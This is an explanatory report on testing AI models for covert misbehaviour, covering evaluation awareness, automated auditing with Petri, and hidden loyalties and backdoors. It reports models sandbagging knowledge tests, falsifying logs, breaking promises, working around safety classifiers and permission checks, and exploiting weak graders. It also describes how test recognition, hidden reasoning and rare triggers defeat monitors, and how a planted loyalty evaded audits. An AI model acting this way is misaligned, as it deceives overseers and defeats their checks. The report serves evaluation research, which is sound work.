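Testers can look for misbehaviour without understanding a model's internals. They give the model a task, a reason to break a rule and a chance to hide the violation, then watch what it does. These tests, called propensity evaluations, are the usual way to look for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer or user would reject. Nobody can observe secret aims directly, so testers count *covert actions*, in which a model does something it should not and conceals it.

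Testing for covert misbehaviour assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. That assumption has become harder to defend, because many models now recognise tests and some behave better when they do.

### Thirteen temptations

OpenAI and Apollo Research designed 13 simulated workplaces in which honest behaviour has a downside. OpenAI used them in the summer of 2025, when it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's half of the exercise. The table shows five of the workplaces.

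| Situation | Covert action |
|---|---|
| To get access to a powerful tool, the model must promise a supervisor not to use it. Using it would later give a much better result. | Breaking the promise |
| The model has to complete a programming task that is impossible. | Submitting work with a false claim that it is finished |
| The model's research funding depends on a success rate staying below a limit, but the true rate is higher. | Adding bugs that look accidental to the script that measures the rate |
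| The model has too little computing power for its task, but a loophole would give it more. | Using the loophole, then misleading the person who asks about it |
| A high score on a knowledge test will cause the developer to remove some of the model's abilities. | Answering wrongly on purpose |

OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model, calculated the share of runs with scheming in each scenario, and averaged the shares. This average doesn't show whether scheming was concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that schemed in 65% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 5%, the same as a model that schemed in 5% of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted, for each model, the scenarios with a rate of zero, those with a rate below 5%, and those with a rate below 50%.

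OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning mode on than off, and OpenAI's o4-mini did about as badly. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same. That is mildly surprising, because the testers had developed most of the scenarios by looking for situations where OpenAI's smaller reasoning models failed.

The models' written reasoning differed more than their scores. When o3 planned to deceive, it usually wrote that down. In the knowledge test, for example, it listed the questions it planned to get wrong. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying. After using the computing loophole, it planned to present the change as a possible misunderstanding. A monitor that searches written reasoning for signs of deception would therefore probably miss more of Opus 4's covert actions than o3's.

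In its half of the exercise, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that no model appeared seriously misaligned.

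The exercise put each company's models through tests that the company had not designed, including some on subjects OpenAI had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing. But neither company could test the other's models as thoroughly as its own. OpenAI used the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, although Anthropic relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI also found that some models identified alignment tests as such without prompting.

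### How o3 came to reason about its graders

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models can be kept from scheming by deliberative alignment, which trains them to reason about written rules before they act. The released version of o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and the researchers found that recognising a test affected how often it misbehaved.

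If covert actions become rarer after training, the model may have become more honest, better at noticing tests, or both. To find out where o3's recognition of tests came from, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026).

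During that period, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training involved alignment scenarios. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The researchers also found an increase on both kinds of test in a broader habit they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might reward, grade or monitor the model.

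In a scenario about falsifying logs, o3's metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise. Incentives seem to matter more. In one version of the knowledge test, a high score would block the model's release, and in another a low score would. Signs of test awareness rose significantly only in the first, which gave o3 a reason to underperform.

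OpenAI then compared o3 late in this period with the version it released, which had also been through alignment training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Underperforming on a knowledge test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

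The result for falsified logs may be an almost complete success, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about its graders. In the knowledge test, the released model did worse than the earlier one, apparently in part because the possible consequences for its release or its abilities influenced its answers. OpenAI described this case as rare.

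Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Some scenarios had high rates of both metagaming and misbehaviour. A model might work out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the tester wants it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. In that case, the model would misbehave more often in the test than in real use.

The remarks are also hard to count, because a search for words like "test" would miss some of them. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for a wide range of things connected with evaluation or deception. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts themselves.

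### Why a low rate in testing can mislead

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. In 1,000 test runs, it behaves well in the 900 it recognises and misbehaves in 5 of the other 100. The tester sees a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate.

More runs would not help. A million of them would only measure the misleading 0.5% more precisely.

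A model may also keep some of its bad habits when it recognises a test. The general formula is:

rate in testing = real rate × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *k*]

Here *r* is the share of tests the model recognises, and *k* is the fraction of its usual misbehaviour that remains when it recognises one. In the example, *r* is 0.9 and *k* is 0. If *k* were 1, the model would behave the same way whether or not it recognised the test, so recognition would not bias the result.

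A tester could in principle calculate the real rate from the measured one, but small errors in *r* greatly change the result. If *k* is 0 and the measured rate is 0.5%, the real rate is 2.5% when the model recognises 80% of tests, 5% when it recognises 90%, and 50% when it recognises 99%.

The same arithmetic applies to training. If a training method taught a model to recognise 90% of tests and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%. A developer could easily mistake this for a 90% reduction in misbehaviour.

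If the tester could identify every run in which the model recognised the test, discarding those runs would solve the problem. In the example, the remaining 100 runs would show the correct rate of 5%. But models don't always write down their suspicions, and the tests they fail to recognise may be unusual in other ways, such as offering a milder temptation.

### Measuring recognition and its effect

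The easiest measure is to have another model read the tested model's written reasoning and count remarks about being tested. This count can change for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this more to the newer model's more frequent and differently worded refusals than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

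Interpretability tools can show signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it never writes this down. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, these tools indicated that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized".

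The 43% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which recognising the test affected a choice, so it gives neither *r* nor *k*. Cheema would like developers to aim for *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in the document that sets out the model's intended values.

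A more direct way to estimate *k* is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Implied *k* |
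|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 0.21 |

If these values of *k* applied to the earlier example, where the real rate is 5% and the model recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 4.7% for Fable 5.1 and 1.4% for Fable 5.2. The two models would therefore look very different in testing despite misbehaving equally often in real use.

The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice called the results very tentative. The values of *k* are also rough, because a model may have suspected a test even without the added line, or may have taken the line as a hint not to cheat.

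Some of peralice's other results suggest the same thing. On a larger set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But on an ordinary programming task with unintentionally flawed scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice suspected that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it has improved mainly in environments it can identify as traps.

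### Petri, the automated auditor

Writing test scenarios by hand is slow, and a model may learn to recognise the ones that testers reuse. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool to automate much of this work, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration between Meridian Labs and AISI's red team.

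Petri works in a loop:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short instruction describing a situation to explore.
2. An *auditor* model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the background instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and the results they return.
3. The *target*, the model under test, responds. The auditor continues the conversation or goes back to an earlier point and tries something else.
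4. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.
5. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seeds.

Suppose an auditor has a seed for testing whether an accounting assistant would help to hide fraud. The auditor might play a finance manager, give the target a fake ledger, and let it discover that the company has paid one invoice twice. If the target reports this openly, the auditor can return to the moment before the discovery and, as the manager, discourage questions. The company is fictional, so the target's actions affect nobody.

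Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) reported results from 181 seeds. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every seed once on each model, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 deceived users more than any other model, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it.

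The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often misbehaviour happens in real use. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are largely arbitrary, because adding seeds that invite deception would raise every model's deception score. To get more varied behaviour, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without their reasoning modes by default, although many customers use those modes and OpenAI's tests of Opus 4 had shown that reasoning can change how often a model schemes.

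The auditor can also reveal the test when a seed is vague, because it tends to fill the gaps with implausible details. Automated judges can misread replies. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests during the exercise with Anthropic, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 but did about as well once OpenAI allowed for grading errors. Using judges from several companies helps, since models from one family may share blind spots, but it cannot remove mistakes that all the judges make.

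### Making the tests more realistic

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clue that reveal a test. Some are part of the situation the test needs, such as the model having unusual authority or contradictory goals. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves strangely or a secret file left in an obvious place.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable clues. Researchers rewrote the seeds with more background, more varied names and subtler temptations. They also added a *realism classifier*, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible.

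| Change | Median fall in test awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative reductions. If a model recognised 90% of tests, a 47.3% reduction would leave it recognising about 47% of them. In the earlier example, the measured rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.5% to 2.6%, which is much closer to the real rate of 5% but still only about half of it.

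The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers reduced what models wrote about being tested, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic expected that this unwritten recognition had also fallen but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the temptation because it now appeared later and among routine material. Those results don't show that the models would handle an incriminating file properly if they noticed it.

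AISI has tried to make test settings more realistic. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool AISI built on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. This setting is a sensible choice because a model that sabotaged safety research there could do unusual damage, but a model trained on AI research papers might recognise it as a possible test.

### Using real conversations

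Testers could replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. They would take a past conversation between a customer and an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. Since a real person wrote the request, it would contain no artificial wording for the model to notice.

Replay works best for a single reply. If the new model opens a different file or sends a different email, the record doesn't contain what would have happened next, so the tester has to invent it. Replayed conversations also include only situations that have already occurred, so a rare opportunity to cause a catastrophe might not appear in them. Customers may also not want the developer to reuse their conversations.

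Developers can also search conversations from real use. OpenAI looked for metagaming in samples of its traffic and confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The rates are not comparable because they come from different models. The models showed no awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during the company's internal use, Mythos 5.1 rarely worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

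Such evidence has a major advantage over results from a simulated office because it comes from real work. But monitoring detects only what the monitor can recognise. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

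A model that can tell when it is being monitored creates the same difficulty as one that can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that the company is less likely to record what the model does. If the model behaves well only when it expects someone to check, the records will make it look safer than it is.

### Suppressing recognition inside the model

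Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to stop it from recognising tests. They find a pattern of activations associated with the idea of being tested, then subtract it while the model works through a scenario. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

When Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. On Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Both results suggest that ordinary tests make these models look better behaved than they are.

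The size of the effect is uncertain. The pattern may capture only part of the model's recognition that it is being tested, in which case the true effect is larger. Changing a model's activations can also disrupt its behaviour in other ways, as steering did in AuditBench, so some of the extra deception might come from confusion. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated patterns of similar strength and seeing whether deception rises as much.

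Training a model not to think about tests would be riskier. A developer could penalise every mention of a test in the model's written reasoning, or every internal sign of such thinking that a probe detects. OpenAI warns that either method may teach the model to avoid detection while it still reasons about its graders. OpenAI is instead using the written mentions to check other detection methods while they are still readable.

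In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued, partly based on its alignment tests, that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models' behaviour was very unlikely. It listed as one limitation of this argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### What outside testers could conclude

Outside testers face the same problem with less time and usually less access. Apollo Research reasonably declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A clean result from a few days of tests would have been hard to interpret, and publishing it might have encouraged more confidence than the evidence supported.

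Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1, which was released in September. The findings from METR's outside tests were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. That conclusion is mainly about the model's ability, so it is little evidence of whether the model would misbehave covertly. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

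Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time the company had done so. AISI had worked on more realistic alignment tests, so its absence removed one of the better-qualified outside checks for covert misbehaviour.

One observed failure can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, even if the tester had little time. The absence of failures is much harder to interpret, because an outside tester would need to know how often the model recognised the tests and how much this changed its behaviour. Finding that out generally requires access to the model's reasoning or activations and time for further experiments.

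### Testing the model or the whole system

Even a test that no model could recognise would leave another gap. Customers use a model inside a product with its own instructions, memory, tools and supervision, and the same model may behave differently in each one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as a function:

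*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

An AI system's behaviour in use can depend on the model's weights, the software around the model, and the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. A test of the weights cannot determine that behaviour unless the software and context are fixed or make no difference.

Their example is a medical assistant that answers questions about drug interactions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Another adds software that makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Only the second system would detect a patient's dangerous allergy, but no score for the model alone could distinguish the two systems because they use identical weights.

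Two trained coders examined 16 existing benchmarks to find out what they measure. None scored whether a system helps users check an answer, for example by citing evidence or stating its uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the system reaches its answer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran three models with four kinds of surrounding instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Coders rated from 0 to 2 how well each reply helped the user check it. Instructions designed to encourage this raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 under all four kinds. A company therefore cannot assume that a safety measure will work with one model because it works with another.

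The obvious objection is that companies build thousands of products on the same model and nobody can test them all, whereas testing the model alone is cheap and allows fair comparisons. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such comparisons are useful. They propose testing each model in a few standard set-ups and publishing a profile of results that states which uses the evidence covers.

Another objection is that companies already watch how their products perform. But the usual measures, such as how many customers return or finish a task, show whether a product serves the company's goals. They can miss confident wrong answers, because a customer who trusts one may well return.

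The formal argument is sound, but it establishes only that tests of a model cannot settle how every system built on it will behave. It does not establish how much behaviour usually varies. The experiment shows that the variation can be large for one property, but it had only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, and it did not measure covert misbehaviour. A model that schemes in many different set-ups would still be a bad choice for almost any product.

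*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a related criticism of tests that ask a model to describe its values or what it would do in a hypothetical situation. An agent in use can act through tools, so its answers may be a poor guide to what it does. OpenAI and Apollo's simulated workplaces avoid this weakness because a model fails only if it carries out the deception.

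People who use models for difficult work sometimes see problems that good test scores don't reveal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes sloppy work and a tendency to oversell results, mainly in Anthropic's models. The researcher often gives them long tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that this makes such faults more common and more visible. One person's experience cannot show how often these faults occur, but it suggests that testers should add tasks that would take a user hours to check, because those give a model the best opportunity to exaggerate its work.

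## Loyal: looking for a hidden allegiance

The pause letter asked for "loyal" AI systems but did not say to whom. The Future of Life Institute's April paper put the end user first. But a model also serves the business that deploys it and the company that developed it, under laws that protect people who may never use it. Any two of these parties can want different things.

| Parties | Example of a conflict |
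|---|---|
| User and business | A shopper asks for the cheapest kettle, but the shop wants to sell its own brand. |
| User and developer | A user asks which AI model to buy, and a rival's is better. |
| User and law | A user wants help hiding income from the tax office. |
| User and public | A user wants 500 fake restaurant reviews. |
| Business and developer | A news site wants a summary of a scandal at the developer. |
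| Business and law | An employer wants its hiring assistant to reject older applicants. |
| Business and public | A factory wants a legal way to release more pollution. |
| Developer and law | An executive wants the model to delete evidence that a court has requested. |
| Developer and public | The developer wants the model to argue against safety rules that would cost it money. |
| Law and public | A government lawfully orders the model to hide news of an epidemic. |

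OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business building on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then the business, then the user, but this order is not strict. A business can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against their basic interests, and Claude can refuse Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical. The law and the public appear in both documents mainly as limits on what these three can ask for, and neither is a source of instructions.

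Neither ranking puts the user first, although the Future of Life Institute wanted that. But both are public, so testers can check whether a model follows them, and customers who object can go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an open loyalty, but that a hidden one is designed to escape them.

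### Who might plant a loyalty, and why

Researchers usually call a hidden loyalty a secret loyalty. A model has one when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls that party the *principal*, which might be a state, a company or a single executive.

The same agenda describes a real case that resembles a hidden loyalty. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a hidden loyalty by this definition, but users would have had trouble telling the difference.

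*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why a deliberate hidden loyalty could be dangerous. Anyone who seizes power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that did their work and were loyal to one leader could remove this obstacle. Hiding that loyalty would be especially useful to the leader, because an army or ministry might install the system believing it served the institution.

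An attacker could plant a loyalty by tampering with training data, as Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought that states were the most likely attackers, but they also worried about AI company executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They thought models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might be able to soon.

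### Why a rare trigger defeats sampling

Most of the evidence about detection comes from simpler *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary safety training. They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it, but this could leave the backdoor in place and teach the model to hide it.

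MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that simple linear probes could detect these models' bad behaviour from their activations. That was encouraging, but it is still unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to deceive its examiners.

Without access to the activations, testers have to come across the trigger. If it appears in one conversation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations have only about a 1% chance of including it. Testers would need about three million for a 95% chance. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident. A list of 2,000 words gives 32 quadrillion possible five-word sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about a million years.

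### Planting a loyalty to a politician

A hidden loyalty may respond to a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find this kind of loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

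The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques, such as asking them directly about their loyalties or writing the first words of their replies. They collected 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

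| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, plus the situation that activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 17% |

Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of almost 10%, so the first three rows do not show that detection is impossible. Petri, the automated auditor, did no better without the name. Its results were hard to interpret even when it had both the name and the situation, because the smallest model sometimes gave loyal-looking replies before any loyalty training.

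Comparing names worked better. When the researchers ran the five techniques with both facts and then swapped in four other politicians, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of replies for the real principal and 4–8% for the others. An auditor who suspects a model is loyal to a particular person can therefore test this, provided they also try people the model is unlikely to favour.

How useful this is depends on the number of suspects. Banerjee is optimistic in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimating about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and AI company leaders. Including every insider with access to training would add 500 to 2,000. The number of situations that could activate a hidden loyalty is much harder to limit. Testing 25 principals in 1,000 situations, 20 times per combination, would take 500,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger considered a full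 search too expensive and suggested starting with the most likely combinations.

Banerjee also proposes having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. But he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable model to do the checking.

The experiment used small models and a crude loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box tools. A better-resourced attacker might plant a subtler loyalty, and an auditor with access to the weights might find more. AuditBench's planted loyalty to Russia is one of the few cases on which researchers have compared white-box and black-box tools.

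### Open favouritism

Some favouritism needs no trigger and appears whenever someone asks about a relevant subject. In September 2025, CAISI, the US testing centre, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of bias the easiest to detect, because testers can ask a model many political questions. But they warn that such tests easily become political, since people disagree about what a neutral answer is. CAISI is also part of a government that competes with China, and a test built from Chinese state narratives cannot show whether American models repeat American ones. A high score doesn't establish loyalty either. A model might repeat a narrative because its developer has to obey Chinese law, or because the narrative was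 common in its training data.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided having to define neutrality by comparing models with each other. They put the same questions to eight models, and another model scored each answer for evasion, refusal and slanted framing. For each question, they calculated

deviation = target model's score − median score of the other models

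and took the median over all the questions. If a model scored 6 on most questions and the others typically scored 2, its deviation would be 4. As a second check, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far the target's lists were from the others.

On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's website deviated significantly from the other models, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive US politics, so the website version was not simply cautious about all politics. Similarly, on 50 questions about Meta, the company's Meta AI chatbot deviated significantly, while its openly released Llama 4 did not.

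These comparisons between hosts are the audit's best evidence because they make it unlikely that general differences between models explain the result. They also mean that a finding about "DeepSeek-R1" is incomplete unless the tester states who hosted the model. The audit cannot show whether the cause was extra training, hidden instructions or a filter.

If every model in the comparison group shared a bias, none would stand out. Most of the models were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that Eastern ones might have given different results. The audit also has to start with a suspicion about a particular subject, so it would probably miss a loyalty nobody had thought of.

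### Siding with the grader

A model can also develop an allegiance that nobody planted. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's work, and the model may learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of helping the people it is supposed to serve. Testers usually can't see the difference, because an honest answer achieves both when the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

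1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described only what each party wanted, so that the model would have no AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but models sometimes recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so and sided with the user.

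The first experiments used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The basic measure was

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants single quotes

with the other party always wanting the opposite. If the two rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the other party would have a negative gap.

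To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly preferred the grader to users. The researchers blamed that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it leaves the method's accuracy least certain for users.

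They then tested four checkpoints of o3 from before any safety training. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning in which OpenAI had found a rise in metagaming. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the gap in the grader's favour grew just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

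The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. The researchers measured how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds that it would break its promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and almost 70 times as high for the late one. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

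The late checkpoint had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued honesty, when it may have valued the reward.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

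The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. The released model also went through alignment training, so the 87% does not describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, that could mean the model does not favour its grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also realise that someone had implanted a belief. The method requires retraining copies of the model, which outside testers can rarely do with a closed model.

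### Checking how the model was made

Tests of a finished model can miss a hidden loyalty, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend protecting and recording the process that produces the model. An auditor would then examine who could have tampered with the model as well as how it behaves.

Training data are the obvious place to start. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random transcripts from each of several training sets and rate how concerning they were. In a set where one transcript in eight was part of the attack, five of the seven transcripts with the highest rating were harmful. In a set where about one in 32 was part of the attack, one of the three top-rated transcripts was harmful. The first sample should have contained about 12 harmful transcripts, so Haiku probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, though a single correctly flagged transcript could be enough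 to start an investigation. The harmful transcripts also encouraged violence openly, and subtler ones could be harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI filter failed to remove the harmful data even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

The size of training datasets also makes filtering difficult. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter caught 99.9% of harmful documents, an attacker would need to insert 1,000 times as many. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about three millionths of a very large model's training data, if the finding for small models applies to it. A stricter filter would also discard more harmless data, which could make the model less capable.

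Other controls do not require anyone to recognise harmful content. Developers can record where each piece of data came from and every change made to it, in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. They can require several people to approve changes to the data or the release of a model. They can also calculate a *hash* of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. Regularly checking that the model serving customers has the same hash would reveal whether an attacker had swapped in another model.

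A hash only shows that the model in use is the one the company approved. If someone planted the loyalty before approval, the hash will still match. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, data and settings at each step so that an auditor could later retrace the run, but the storage needed would probably be enormous. Making training exactly repeatable would help, and they say this needs more research.

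The controls also slow down work, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Splitting knowledge of the data filters among several teams makes it harder for one employee to defeat them all, but then only a few people understand the whole system. Requiring two signatures offers little protection if an executive can overrule the signatories or choose them. Outsiders could provide a check on executives, and Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* calls for third parties to assess training runs. They would need access to records that developers now keep private.

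## Safe beyond a reasonable doubt: written safety cases and the arithmetic of testing

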